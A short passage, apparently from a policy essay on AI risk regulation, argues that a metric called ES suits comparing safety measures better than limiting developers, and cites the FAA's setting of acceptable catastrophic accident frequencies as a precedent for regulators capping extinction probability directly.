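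ES is therefore more defensible for comparing safety measures under fixed assumptions than as a limit on a developer. For extinction, a regulator could instead limit the probability directly and avoid putting a price on lives. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Compliance would be much harder for an AI regulator to check, but calculating ES would require estimating the same probability.
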